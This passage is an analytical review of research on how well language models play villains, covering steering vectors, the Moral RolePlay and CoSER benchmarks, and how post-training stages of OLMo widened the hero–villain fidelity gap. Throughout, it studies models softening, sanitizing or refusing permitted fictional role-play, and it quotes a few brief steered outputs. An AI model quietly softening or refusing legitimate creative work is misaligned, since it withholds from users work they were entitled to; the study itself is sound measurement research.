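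The base model scored 0.0 with both methods, which Clark thinks may reflect a lack of instruction following. That is plausible, because the evil, sycophantic and impolite vectors all steered an OLMo 3 base model when the prompts suited it. Failed steering is also weak evidence that a model lacks a trait, because steering can fail even when the model represents the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes factual concepts in the small model Gemma 2 2B that a flexible classifier could detect in the activations, although adding a direction to those activations had no effect on the output.

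### From a trait to a whole character

Successful steering shows that a model represents a trait in a form that can affect its writing, but not that the model could play a character with that trait. Each test text in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study was at most 64 tokens long, about the length of a short paragraph, and the judge looked for one quality.

After 21 billion tokens, for example, the steered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors with "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". Within a few lines, Alex was wandering through "the world of the living, killing and maiming", and the text no longer mentioned the competitors. The judge gave this text 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence. A checkpoint like this associates Alex with cruelty, but it could hardly sustain a scene with a believable villain. Role-play scores for OLMo 3.1 after each stage of post-training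 measure that skill more directly.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared traits with fuller characters in the post-trained model Llama 3.1 8B. They used both steering and prompting to elicit each of 50 behaviors. A judge scored how strongly the answers showed the target behavior, from 0 to 100.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
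| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting for traits but scored far lower for people. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but does not easily supply the facts, vocabulary and consistency needed to play a particular person. Prompting scored 89.1 for public figures, so the model was able to play them, and the low steering score was due to the method. Steerability therefore cannot show whether a model is able to play a full character. The results for misaligned behaviors need more caution because Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing data, which brings back the selection problem for the targets that a model is most likely to refuse.

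Steering also made the answers worse. Their average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and they often strayed from the question. A high trait score may therefore come partly from text that is poor role-play. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied their coherence filter to the texts used to build a vector, and one steered text scored 90.9 for evil but only 18.8 for coherence.

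A stricter control is to compare trait scores at equal coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports the trait score each steering method reaches when coherence is 80, and again when coherence matches that of prompted answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a plain difference-of-means vector scored 49.8 in the first comparison and 30.2 in the second, while the best method scored 99.1 and 76.5. The same model can thus look barely or almost fully steerable, depending on the method and on how much coherence the researcher is willing to lose.

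## Eighteen finished models playing heroes and villains

Role-play benchmarks usually give a model a full character profile and a scene to act in, because playing a whole character takes more than showing one trait. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University built one called Moral RolePlay to find out whether models play villains worse than heroes. *Too Good to be Bad*, which reports the results, was posted in November 2025 and published in the *Findings* of the ACL language-processing conference in July 2026. All the models tested had finished post-training, so the results don't show what any stage of training changed. Every model played both heroes and villains, so its performance as heroes provides a benign baseline for its performance as villains.

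### From heroes to villains

The characters come from a collection of literary scenes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled each character with traits such as "loyal" or "manipulative" and assigned it to one of four moral levels. The test set has 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, is at Level 1, and the sadistic young king Joffrey Baratheon is at Level 4. The egoists at Level 3 put their own interests first but do not necessarily mean harm.

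Each prompt begins "You are an expert actor" and includes an instruction to stay in character throughout, the character's profile, and the scene. The researchers chose this wording to present villainy as a performance, which should make refusals less likely. The model continues the scene, and an LLM judge scores how faithfully it portrayed the character.

| Moral level | Average score | Negative trait labels |
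|---|---|---|
| 1, moral paragons | 3.21 | 2 |
| 2, flawed but good | 3.14 | 89 |
| 3, egoists | 2.71 | 514 |
| 4, villains | 2.62 | 934 |

Most of the fall comes between Levels 2 and 3, where the average drops by 0.43. It drops by only 0.09 between egoists (Level 3) and villains (Level 4), although villains have nearly twice as many negative traits. Four models (GLM-4.6, Kimi K2, o3 and Qwen3-Max) played villains slightly better than egoists. If models were mainly holding back from portraying harm, the drop would probably be larger at Level 4, where the characters set out to hurt people. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful makes selfishness hard for them to portray. That would explain the drop at Level 3, but so would a general difficulty with characters who hide their motives.

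The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt. For 12 of the models, they compared "You are playing the role of" with "You are the character of". The difference between heroes and villains was 0.59 points with the first wording and 0.52 with the second.

The paper also compares seven models with reasoning on and off. The average villain score was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without it, which the paper takes as a sign that reasoning can slightly hinder villain role-play. The fuller results give little support for this, because reasoning lowered the villain score in four models and raised it in three, with changes ranging from −0.15 to +0.11.

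### How deductions become a score

The judge lists every inconsistency between the performance and the character's profile, and rates each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks.

In one scene, the scheming fairy queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, wrote the scene as a shouting match. The judge deducted 5 points because Maeve gave away the location of a key, and 3 because she snarled and raged. If she had ten turns, her score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. GLM-4.6 wrote a subtler scene, and its Maeve lost only 4 points, for one reckless provocation. If she also had ten turns, her score would be 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 4.1.

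The last term is a length bonus, which compensates for the extra chances to make mistakes in a longer performance. Four more turns add 0.6 points, about as much as the average difference between heroes and villains. *Too Good to be Bad* does not report how many turns characters had at each level. If villains spoke less often than heroes and lost the same number of points, the formula alone would give them lower scores.

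### Heroes as a benign baseline

As a benign baseline, a model's hero score estimates its acting skill. Villain scores can fall below that for several reasons. Let d be the points lost because villains are harder to play, b the points lost to a judge that marks villains down unfairly, and w the points lost because the model holds back. Then

hero score − villain score = d + b + w.

The villain score depends on general acting skill as well as on these three losses. Subtracting it from the hero score removes the effect of skill, so the gap is better evidence about willingness. The table shows eight of the 18 entries, with scores from the main results.

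| Model | Arena rating | Heroes | Villains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 1422 | 3.41 | 2.96 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 1415 | 3.37 | 2.82 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2 | 1415 | 3.10 | 2.79 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1451 | 3.42 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 1445 | 3.35 | 2.54 | 0.81 |
| Grok-4 | 1413 | 2.87 | 2.54 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1391 | 3.26 | 2.41 | 0.85 |
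| Qwen3-Max | 1423 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0.50 |

Ranking the models by gap changes the order considerably. Qwen3-Max is last of the 18 by villain score but has the fifth-smallest gap, because it also plays heroes badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro is fourth by villain score, but its gap is larger than average. Grok-4 ranks thirteenth on the researchers' villain leaderboard but has the second-smallest gap.

If difficulty and judge bias lower every model's villain score by the same number of points, their combined effect can be no more than 0.31, the smallest gap of any model, because unwillingness cannot raise a villain score. Unwillingness would then account for at least 0.28 of the average gap of 0.59. But the assumption of an equal effect is doubtful, since a model might write noble speeches well and schemes badly. The smallest of the 18 gaps is also probably small partly by chance.

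A gap can also shrink because a model gets worse at playing heroes. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3-Max's hero score from 3.19 to 2.83 and its villain score from 2.48 to 2.33, so the gap fell from 0.71 to 0.50. Researchers should therefore publish both scores along with the gap.

### Matching models by their chat ratings

Another control is to match capability by comparing models that are about equally good at something else. The paper lists each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max have almost the same rating, but GLM-4.6 has the highest villain score of all the models and Qwen3-Max has the lowest.

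GLM-4.6 beats Qwen3-Max by 0.63 points at playing villains and by 0.58 points at playing heroes, so nearly all of the difference is present in harmless roles too. This suggests that the two models differ in acting skill despite their equal ratings, and that little of the villain difference comes from something specific to villains, such as willingness.

Across all 18 entries, the correlation between Arena rating and villain score is 0.04, as computed from the published leaderboard. The researchers conclude that general chat ability is a poor predictor of villain role-play. But the ratings run only from 1380 to 1451, and on Arena's scale a 71-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 60% of the time. Even a real relationship is hard to see among models this similar. With 18 independent models, a correlation of 0.04 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about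 −0.4 to 0.5, and there are only 15 different models here, because three appear twice, with reasoning on and off.

Arena ratings may also partly measure willingness. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up. Arena voters probably mark down refusals too. If so, two models with the same rating can differ in both skill and willingness, as can two models with the same role-play score.

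The hero score is a better basis for matching. Its correlation with the villain score is 0.54, or 0.38 without Qwen3-Max, though part of this must come from using the same judge and formula for both. GLM-4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost equal hero scores, but their villain scores differ by 0.21. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning on, also have similar hero scores, and their villain scores differ by 0.28. These differences are less than half the 0.63 between GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, but they are better evidence of an effect specific to villains.

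Harmless characters who need a villain's skills would be an even better match. For example, an undercover detective has to lie convincingly to a kidnapper, and a general has to mislead an enemy army. A model that plays these parts well but fails at a deceitful villain probably has the skill but isn't using it for the villain.

### Is safety training the cause?

The researchers attribute the gap to safety training. They note that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, rank low as villains despite high Arena ratings. The gaps give this some support, averaging 0.72 for the four Claude entries and 0.56 for the other 14. But DeepSeek-V3 has the largest gap, and the researchers have no measure of how much safety training each model received. Claude also differs from the other models in its data, size and design, any of which could affect how it plays villains.

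One rival explanation is that villains are harder for anyone to play. They often have to lie, plan ahead and conceal what they want. A model also has fewer examples of them to learn from if its training data resemble this collection, in which only 2.6% of the 54,591 portrayals are villains. Some differences between villains are hard to explain by morality. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* share four of their five labels (malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative). Yet the average penalty was 3.70 for Kate and 1.89 for Lilith, so something else about the characters or their scenes must matter a great deal.

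A fairer comparison keeps the character fixed and changes only the morality. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) used moral and immoral characters with profiles of similar length and detail, and the immoral ones still scored lower in all five models tested. They then rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones and the reverse. On one benchmark, making characters immoral lowered a large Qwen model's score by 0.82 points, while making them moral raised it by only 0.26. Rewriting may itself make a profile less coherent. If that lowers scores by the same amount in both directions, the effect of morality is the midpoint of the two figures, 0.54 points.

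This is good evidence that the gap comes from a character's morality rather than its fame or the length of its profile. It doesn't rule out difficulty as a cause, because turning a kind character into a cruel one may also give the model more lying and scheming to write.

### Whether the judge dislikes villains

The judge is also a language model, and its own safety training might lead it to mark villains down. *Too Good to be Bad* does not name the judge model or compare its scores with human ratings. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong language models judging ordinary chat agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But that is little evidence that a judge would fairly score a convincing portrayal of a torturer.

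Jun and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because human raters in their study showed the same preference for moral characters as the LLM judge. The judge's bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, unless people share it. But one of their two benchmarks includes "toxicity control" among its five criteria, so a model could lose points for playing a villain well.

The penalties for individual traits also fit poorly with a simple dislike of villainy by the judge or the models. Characters with negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones, and the researchers take this as evidence that models struggle with traits that conflict with safety training. But among common traits, loyal heroes averaged 3.43 and cruel villains 3.33. Loyal villains averaged 3.74, while the highest penalty on the researchers' list of hard villain traits was 3.55,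 for hypocritical villains. Loyalty may be difficult because the model has to keep track of relationships, which is a matter of ability.

### Shouting instead of scheming

Claude's version of Maeve illustrates what the researchers call superficial villainy, in which a model replaces manipulation with open aggression. They suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than it discourages anger. If so, the model can write the manipulation but doesn't, which would be a form of softening.

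It could also be a lack of skill. To write a good manipulator, a model has to track what each character knows and decide what to reveal, and revealing the location of the key looks like a failure to do this. The aggression is also hard to call a milder version of the part, since Claude's king threatened to send Maeve back "in pieces". One scene can't settle the question, but researchers could test it by giving the same model the part of the undercover detective. If the detective also starts shouting, the model probably can't write manipulation well. A subtle detective would suggest that it was holding back with Maeve.

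Refusals make the scores harder to interpret because the researchers did not report how many there were, though the actor prompt may have made them rare. The scoring formula has no special rule for refusals. If the judge treated a one-turn refusal as a single severe inconsistency, it would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 2.15, less than half a point below the average villain. A model that refused some villains could therefore have nearly the same average as one that played them all badly.

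Counting refusals would be easy. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three LLM judges to label refusals in translations and summaries, and their agreement was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judges could not score sanitizing consistently, and the researchers dropped that measure. Sanitizing is close to softening, so adding a refusal count to Moral RolePlay would still leave the harder problem of measuring softening.

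Scoring more specific criteria separately might help distinguish a model that softens a hostile character from one that drops the role. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) describes a test in which a hostile game character has to follow separate rules to "maintain menace" and "stay in character". A character who becomes friendly without leaving the story breaks only the first rule, while one who turns into a helpful assistant breaks both.

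### Choosing the villain's side

Choosing what a character would do takes much less acting skill than writing a scene. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas, each with one option that matched the role's assigned values and one that matched ordinary morality. A judge recorded which side the model took and whether it had weighed the alternative.

Claude Haiku 4.5 took the role's side in 13% of cases, GLM-4.6 in 42% and DeepSeek-V3 in 51%. Making the dilemmas harder barely changed the choices, which suggests that trouble following a complicated situation was not why models chose morality over the role. The judging is fairly reliable. Four LLM judges labeled the same answers and put the share that took the role's side at 9% to 13%, and three people who labeled a sample came within a percentage point of the main judge. However, labeling which side an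 answer took is easier than scoring a performance, because the model has already picked an option.

DeepSeek-V3 has the largest hero–villain gap in Moral RolePlay but took the role's side more often than most models in RoleCDE, which counts against reading a large gap as unwillingness. Kimi K2 fits that reading better, since it has the smallest gap and took the role's side 56% of the time, though the two studies may have used different versions of it.

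A low share in RoleCDE doesn't always indicate unwillingness either. Lai and colleagues started from ordinary roles and had GPT-4o generate values that opposed the moral ones. One dilemma features a community leader whose profile describes her as connecting her neighborhood, but whose assigned value puts personal gain above the community. A model that chooses harmony may be playing the profile faithfully. Refusals may also have affected the results. GPT-5.1's four answer categories add up to only 85% of cases. If the other 15% were refusals, the model took the role's side in 29% of the dilemmas it answered, rather than the reported 25%.

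The fine-tuning experiment is more informative. Lai and colleagues trained two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on answers that took the role's side. Both models then took that side more often in all eight categories of role. Their scores on an ordinary role-play benchmark stayed about the same, and the largest drop in any word-overlap measure was from 0.238 to 0.210. This suggests that willingness can change separately from ability, though counting words shared with a reference answer is a crude way to measure role-play ability.

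### Training on villains, and a gentler Joker

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 8B on about 25,000 role-play dialogues each, varying the share of villains from 0% to 50%. As that share increased, scores rose on multiple-choice questions about a character's knowledge, style and hostile social behavior, but fell on questions about offensive and biased language.

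Tang and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between safety and role-play. They show that training can improve a model's understanding of villains, but villain dialogues provide both practice and examples of the model agreeing to play villains, so the improvement could come from ability or willingness. Their comparison of nine finished models is weaker evidence for a trade-off because they converted each model's safety and role-play scores into shares that add up to 1. One share has to fall whenever the other rises.

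They also developed a training method that makes a model more cautious when a question touches on a villain's crimes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised Llama 3's safety score from 0.55 to 0.65 and its role-play score from 0.59 to 0.63. A Mistral model also became safer, but its role-play score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The method trains for good role-play as well as safety, so the results don't isolate the effect of safety training, but they show that a model can become safer without becoming worse at role-play overall.

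Such averages can hide differences that appear in individual answers. When asked whether he ever draws a line, the ordinary fine-tuned model's Joker replied, "Lines? What are those?" The more cautious model's Joker said, "I won't hurt children". This is a clear example of softening, because he spoke fluently, stayed in character and gave no sign that the model had made him gentler. Three graduate students compared dialogues with five villains and judged the cautious model's role-play to be about as good as that of the alternatives. Softening may therefore lower a model's score only slightly, and a small hero–villain gap is only weak evidence that a model played its villains without softening them.

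Neither this experiment nor the comparison of finished models shows how a standard stage of post-training affects the gap. Jun and colleagues examined this by measuring the gap in one model before and after DPO.

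## One model after each stage of post-training

Jun and colleagues had the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct play the same characters. This model is a larger relative of the OLMo 3 model in which steering toward evil had less effect after DPO. Each stage of training started from the previous checkpoint, so differences in size, architecture or pretraining data can't explain why one checkpoint scores lower than another. Such differences complicated the comparison of finished models in *Too Good to be Bad*. Both studies use moral characters as a benign baseline.

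### Matching the characters

Jun and colleagues built 211 character profiles, 109 of well-known figures from films, television, anime and games, and 102 of invented people. All the profiles follow one template with 28 fields under five headings: personal attributes (such as name and age), personality traits, relationships, motivations and abilities.

GPT-4o rated the morality of each profile from 1 to 10. The 105 profiles that scored 5 or lower counted as immoral, and the other 106 as moral. Three graduate students labeled 40 of the profiles, and their majority label matched GPT-4o's for 90% of them. The two groups were also close in length and detail, with the immoral profiles averaging 570 words and 142 separate facts, and the moral ones 609 words and 155 facts.

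The main test came from an earlier benchmark. In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to score whole scenes with several characters. The model under test plays every character, each through a separate prompt, while another model describes the surroundings. Jun and colleagues put three characters from the same work into each scene and let it run for 18 turns. GPT-4o then listed the flaws and rated their severity. It gave three scores:

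- anthropomorphism, or how far the characters speak and act like people
- character fidelity, or how well they match their profiles
- storyline quality, or how natural and engaging the story is

Each score starts at 100 and loses points for flaws, down to a minimum of 0, according to *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark.

Each score covers a whole scene rather than an individual character. Jun and colleagues called a scene moral if it had at most one immoral character, and immoral if it had two or three, so both kinds of scene can mix heroes and villains. This mixing probably makes the gap smaller than it would be between scenes with three heroes and scenes with three villains. A badly played hero could also account for part of an immoral scene's low score.

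### Better stories, less faithful villains

| Score | SFT, moral | SFT, immoral | DPO, moral | DPO, immoral | RLVR, moral | RLVR, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 10.78 | 6.02 | 13.53 | 6.32 | 15.47 | 10.56 |
| Character fidelity | 15.88 | 13.44 | 16.67 | 7.01 | 15.24 | 7.58 |
| Storyline quality | 32.45 | 26.66 | 46.08 | 39.95 | 49.71 | 42.72 |
| Average | 19.70 | 15.37 | 25.42 | 17.79 | 26.81 | 20.28 |

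DPO raised the average role-play scores, though less so in immoral scenes. Fidelity, however, rose only slightly in moral scenes, from 15.88 to 16.67, and fell by almost half in immoral scenes, from 13.44 to 7.01.

Storyline quality in the immoral scenes rose by half over the same stage. After DPO, the model told better stories, but its characters resembled their profiles less. Softened characters fit these scores better than refusals do. Frequent refusals would have ruined the stories, whereas a crime boss made more reasonable can still move a plot along, so refusals probably weren't the main cause of the weaker resemblance.

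Both averages rose again after RLVR, and the gap between them stayed large, at 6.53 points. The fidelity gap narrowed from 9.66 to 7.66 points, mostly because fidelity fell in moral scenes, while in immoral scenes it recovered by only 0.57 points. Jun and colleagues suggest that training on checkable tasks such as math and coding incidentally improved role-play. But Ettinger and colleagues also included general chat in this stage, which could have improved dialogue more directly.

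### Difference-in-differences

Economists often have to separate the effect of a policy from changes that would have happened anyway. In one method, difference-in-differences, they measure the change in a group the policy affected, then subtract the change over the same period in a group it did not affect.

Here, the moral scenes show how much a stage of training improved role-play when the model had little reason to hold back. If I is the score in immoral scenes, M is the score in moral scenes, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later checkpoints, then

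difference-in-differences = (I₁ − I₀) − (M₁ − M₀).

From SFT to DPO, this gives

average: (17.79 − 15.37) − (25.42 − 19.70) = 2.42 − 5.72 = −3.30

fidelity: (7.01 − 13.44) − (16.67 − 15.88) = −6.43 − 0.79 = −7.22.

If immoral scenes had gained as many points as moral ones, their average after DPO would have been 21.09 instead of 17.79. (The paper prints the average gap after SFT as −4.53, but the averages in the same table differ by 4.33. Using the printed gap would give −3.10 instead of −3.30.)

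Comparing the gap between hero and villain scores at two checkpoints removes part of its ambiguity. Any extra difficulty or judge bias that lowers villains' scores by the same number of points at both checkpoints cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other, so it can't explain why the gap grew.

The calculation assumes that greater skill would raise moral and immoral scores by the same number of points, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Skill might instead raise both scores by the same percentage. The moral average rose by 29% at DPO, and a 29% rise in the immoral average would have taken it to 19.83. The shortfall would then be 2.04 points rather than 3.30.

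A known weakness of the method is that its result can depend on the scale used for the scores. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that trends that are parallel in the original units are generally not parallel in logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal differences. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the choice of scale stops mattering only if a stricter condition holds for the whole distribution of scores, not just the average. Nobody has shown how skill affects CoSER scores, so it is worth doing the calculation with both raw scores and logarithms.

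The table shows how far the immoral scores ended up below or above what the moral scores would predict.

| Score | SFT to DPO, points | SFT to DPO, percent | SFT to RLVR, points | SFT to RLVR, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | −2.45 | −16% | −0.15 | +22% |
| Character fidelity | −7.22 | −50% | −5.22 | −41% |
| Storyline quality | −0.34 | +6% | −1.20 | +5% |
| Average | −3.30 | −10% | −2.20 | −3% |

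Only the fidelity result is large on both scales and at both checkpoints. By the end of training, the average had fallen just 3% behind on the percentage scale, and the sign of the storyline quality result depends on the scale. Jun and colleagues conclude that training after SFT substantially widened the overall gap, but the evidence is much stronger for fidelity than for the average.

The fidelity result also depends less on the parallel trends assumption, because fidelity in immoral scenes fell outright. A general gain in skill, even one that was smaller for villains, could not have caused that drop. The true loss may be larger than the measured one, because a scene that already scores close to 0 has little room to fall.

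Jun and colleagues report a significance level for each gap, which does not test whether the gap changed between stages. The level for the average gap after SFT implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 2 points. If the error was similar after DPO and the two estimates were independent, the change of −3.30 would have a standard error of nearly 3 points and could easily be due to chance. For fidelity, the levels imply a standard error of at most about 2.3 points after RLVR. If the standard errors at the other stages were similar, the change of −7.22 would be more than twice its standard error. Comparing the same scenes across checkpoints would give a more precise test.

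### Rewriting heroes as villains

The rewritten profiles mentioned earlier test the effect of morality more directly. Jun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite moral profiles as immoral and immoral ones as moral. The rewrites kept the personal attributes, and Haiku had to preserve the writing style and the number of facts and keep the length within 5% of the original. Two finished models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, then played the original and rewritten characters.

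| Model | Moral, original | Rewritten as immoral | Immoral, original | Rewritten as moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 38.06 | 15.89 | 29.66 | 33.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.82 | 24.93 | 35.60 | 37.39 |

Rewriting moral characters as immoral lowered Qwen's score by 22.17 points, while the reverse raised it by only 3.47. Characters rewritten as immoral also scored 14 points lower than characters who were originally immoral, so rewriting itself seems to lower scores. If it lowers them equally in both directions, rewriting accounts for 9.35 points of the 22.17-point drop and morality for the other 12.82.

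The cause may be that Claude rewrote each field separately, so the new fields may not have fitted together. For example, a newly cruel character might still have friendships that make sense only for someone kind. A clash between a famous name and an unfamiliar personality does not seem to be the cause. In a separate test, Jun and colleagues swapped the personal attributes of well-known and invented characters, and the average CoSER scores changed by no more than about one point.

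The DeepSeek results are less certain because the paper gives two sets of averages for its original characters. The breakdown by type of score gives 42.82 for moral scenes and 37.60 for immoral ones. With those figures, turning moral characters immoral still lowers the score by 17.89 points, but turning immoral characters moral has almost no effect (−0.21 instead of +1.79).

Jun and colleagues also changed only part of a profile. Making just the motivations section immoral lowered Qwen's score for moral characters by 12.17 points, and changing only the "goal" field lowered it by 12.11. The reverse changes to immoral characters raised their scores by 2.37 and 0.33 points, respectively.

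Because these edits left everything else the same, fame and differences elsewhere in the profile can't explain the whole effect. But the edits can also make a profile contradict itself. If it describes a compassionate doctor whose goal is to ruin her patients, a model that plays either the compassion or the goal will miss the other, and the judge could deduct points for that. The small gains in the other direction suggest that such contradictions account for a large part of the loss.

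The researchers also ran all these tests on PersonaGym, an interview benchmark in which each character answers single questions. The earlier estimate of 0.54 points for Qwen came from this benchmark. One of its five equally weighted scores is toxicity control, and more toxic answers score lower on it, as *MOA* (2025) explains. For the original characters, Qwen's immoral answers scored 1.48 points lower on toxicity control and at most 0.08 points lower on any other score. Toxicity control therefore accounts for about 0.30 of Qwen's overall gap of 0.33 points, so the PersonaGym gap is poor evidence that models play immoral characters badly. CoSER is the better test of whether they do because it has no toxicity score.

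### Lost skill or withheld skill

The rewrites support the view that immoral content lowers scores in finished models. They don't show what DPO changed, because Jun and colleagues did not repeat them at each stage of OLMo's training. Difference-in-differences also can't show whether DPO made the model less able to write cruelty or less willing to, because either change would have lowered fidelity in immoral scenes and left it steady in moral ones.

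A broad loss of skill is unlikely. Ettinger and colleagues report results for the same three checkpoints on other tests, including AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat answers with those of a reference model.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Varied reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
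| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Chat and reasoning scores improved a great deal at the DPO stage, while the score for following precise instructions barely changed. The safety score fell slightly, so a general rise in caution does not explain why the model played villains less faithfully.

Tests on the smaller OLMo 3 7B support the same conclusion. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, asked its checkpoints for harmful help. After SFT, 3.0% of the Instruct model's answers to one set of requests and 4.8% of its answers to another were unsafe. DPO raised both rates, which were 3.9% and 9.8% in the final model. But training could make a model slightly more compliant with requests for real help with a crime and still make the criminals it plays gentler.

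Jun and colleagues suggest that DPO favors helpful or benign answers that people prefer, which can weaken a model's fidelity to immoral profiles. For OLMo, the preferences came largely from other models. Besides the pairs of Qwen answers described earlier, Ettinger and colleagues used sets of answers that GPT-4.1 had judged. About 10% of the DPO prompts came from safety datasets, compared with 5% of the SFT prompts. The safety prompts could have taught the model to avoid dark material, but the lower safety scores are evidence against any simple version of this explanation. The model might instead have learned to write characters the way the large Qwen model does. Training on the same preference data without the safety prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

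Some of the best evidence that finished models can play villains more faithfully comes from a method that Jun and colleagues developed to improve them. It changes how a model picks each token, without any further training. The model first scores every possible next token using the full profile, then again using a profile without the immoral fields. The two scores combine as

new score = full + α × (full − cleaned),

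where α sets the strength and was 1 in the experiments. If a threat scores 4 with the full profile and 1 with the cleaned one, its new score is 4 + (4 − 1) = 7. A polite line that scores 4 both times stays at 4. The method therefore strengthens whatever the immoral fields contribute.

Mistral Small's fidelity in immoral scenes rose from 15.78 to 24.38, while its fidelity in moral scenes fell slightly, from 27.12 to 26.22. Qwen3-8B's fidelity in immoral scenes more than doubled, from 6.39 to 14.38. The weights had not changed, so both models already had the knowledge needed to do better. The improvement also makes it less likely that the judge prefers nice characters, since such a judge should have scored the stronger villains lower.

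This does not quite prove unwillingness, because the method draws attention to the immoral fields and so would also help a model that had merely lost track of them in a long prompt. The researchers also did not try it on OLMo. If it brought OLMo's fidelity after DPO back to the level after SFT, a permanent loss of skill would be unlikely to explain the drop. It could also help to ask each checkpoint which of two lines suits the villain. A checkpoint that picked the right line but wrote a gentler one would still understand the character.

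OLMo's PersonaGym results give a rough idea of how such a test might turn out. In interviews, the final model scored 4.65 out of 5 for consistency with its profiles when playing immoral characters and 4.72 when playing moral ones. It could evidently answer questions about as consistently playing a villain as playing a hero. But giving single answers is much easier than playing an 18-turn scene, and differences in skill can be hard to see in scores this close to the maximum.

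### Measuring role-play, refusals and tool use separately

OLMo's results do not include a count of refusals during role-play. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Yipeng Wang, Ziwei Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats refusals and role-play separately. It describes how the Chinese game developer Kuaishou turned Qwen3-8B into its own model for playing game characters. Qwen3-8B could already follow instructions and call software tools, so it was not a base model in the usual sense.

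For supervised fine-tuning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters and a smaller model played the users. Some simulated users were uncooperative or tried to trick the character. Reinforcement learning then rewarded replies that followed the formatting rules, were short enough and did not repeat earlier lines. The reward had no term for safety or for how faithfully the model played its character.

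The last step was distillation, in which the original Qwen3-8B learned to match the predictions of the model trained for role-play. The aim was to add the new skills without losing the old ones.

| Score out of 100 | Start | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, general characters | 85.30 | 86.21 | 86.02 | 86.07 |
| Consistency, the game's characters | 85.14 | 90.92 | 90.61 | 92.08 |
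| Avoiding political topics | 81.95 | 97.74 | 97.36 | 97.39 |
| Refusing sexual content | 95.20 | 97.87 | 98.16 | 97.87 |
| Resisting attempts to break the role | 42.49 | 73.51 | 74.68 | 79.37 |
| Tool use | 24.83 | 12.53 | 12.55 | 24.78 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model avoided political topics far more often, but its consistency in playing characters held steady or improved. If the political requests had been part of a single role-play score that counted refusals as zero, the same training could have seemed to make the model worse at role-play. The separate scores show that a model can decline more requests without becoming less able to play characters.

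However, these results provide little evidence about willingness to play villains, because Yipeng Wang and colleagues did not score moral and immoral characters separately. A character can also avoid a political topic without leaving the role, so the refusals may not have interfered with the role-play. The score for resisting attempts to break the role is even harder to interpret, because a model can improve on it either by becoming more committed to the character or by getting better at spotting tricks.

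The model's tool-use score fell by half during supervised fine-tuning while its role-play stayed strong, so general ability would have been a misleading guide to role-play ability. On one set of tool-use tests, accuracy fell from 75.83 to 71.92 when the model had to make a single call, but from 93.00 to 0.50 when it had to make several at once. Distillation brought the overall tool-use score back to its starting level, and consistency in playing characters remained high.

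For general characters, reinforcement learning raised the score for varied wording from 85.23 to 94.92 and the score for suitable length from 81.76 to 98.50. Consistency hardly changed. A judge giving one overall mark might have mistaken the tidier replies for better acting. The rise in OLMo's average after DPO similarly hid the loss of fidelity in its immoral scenes.

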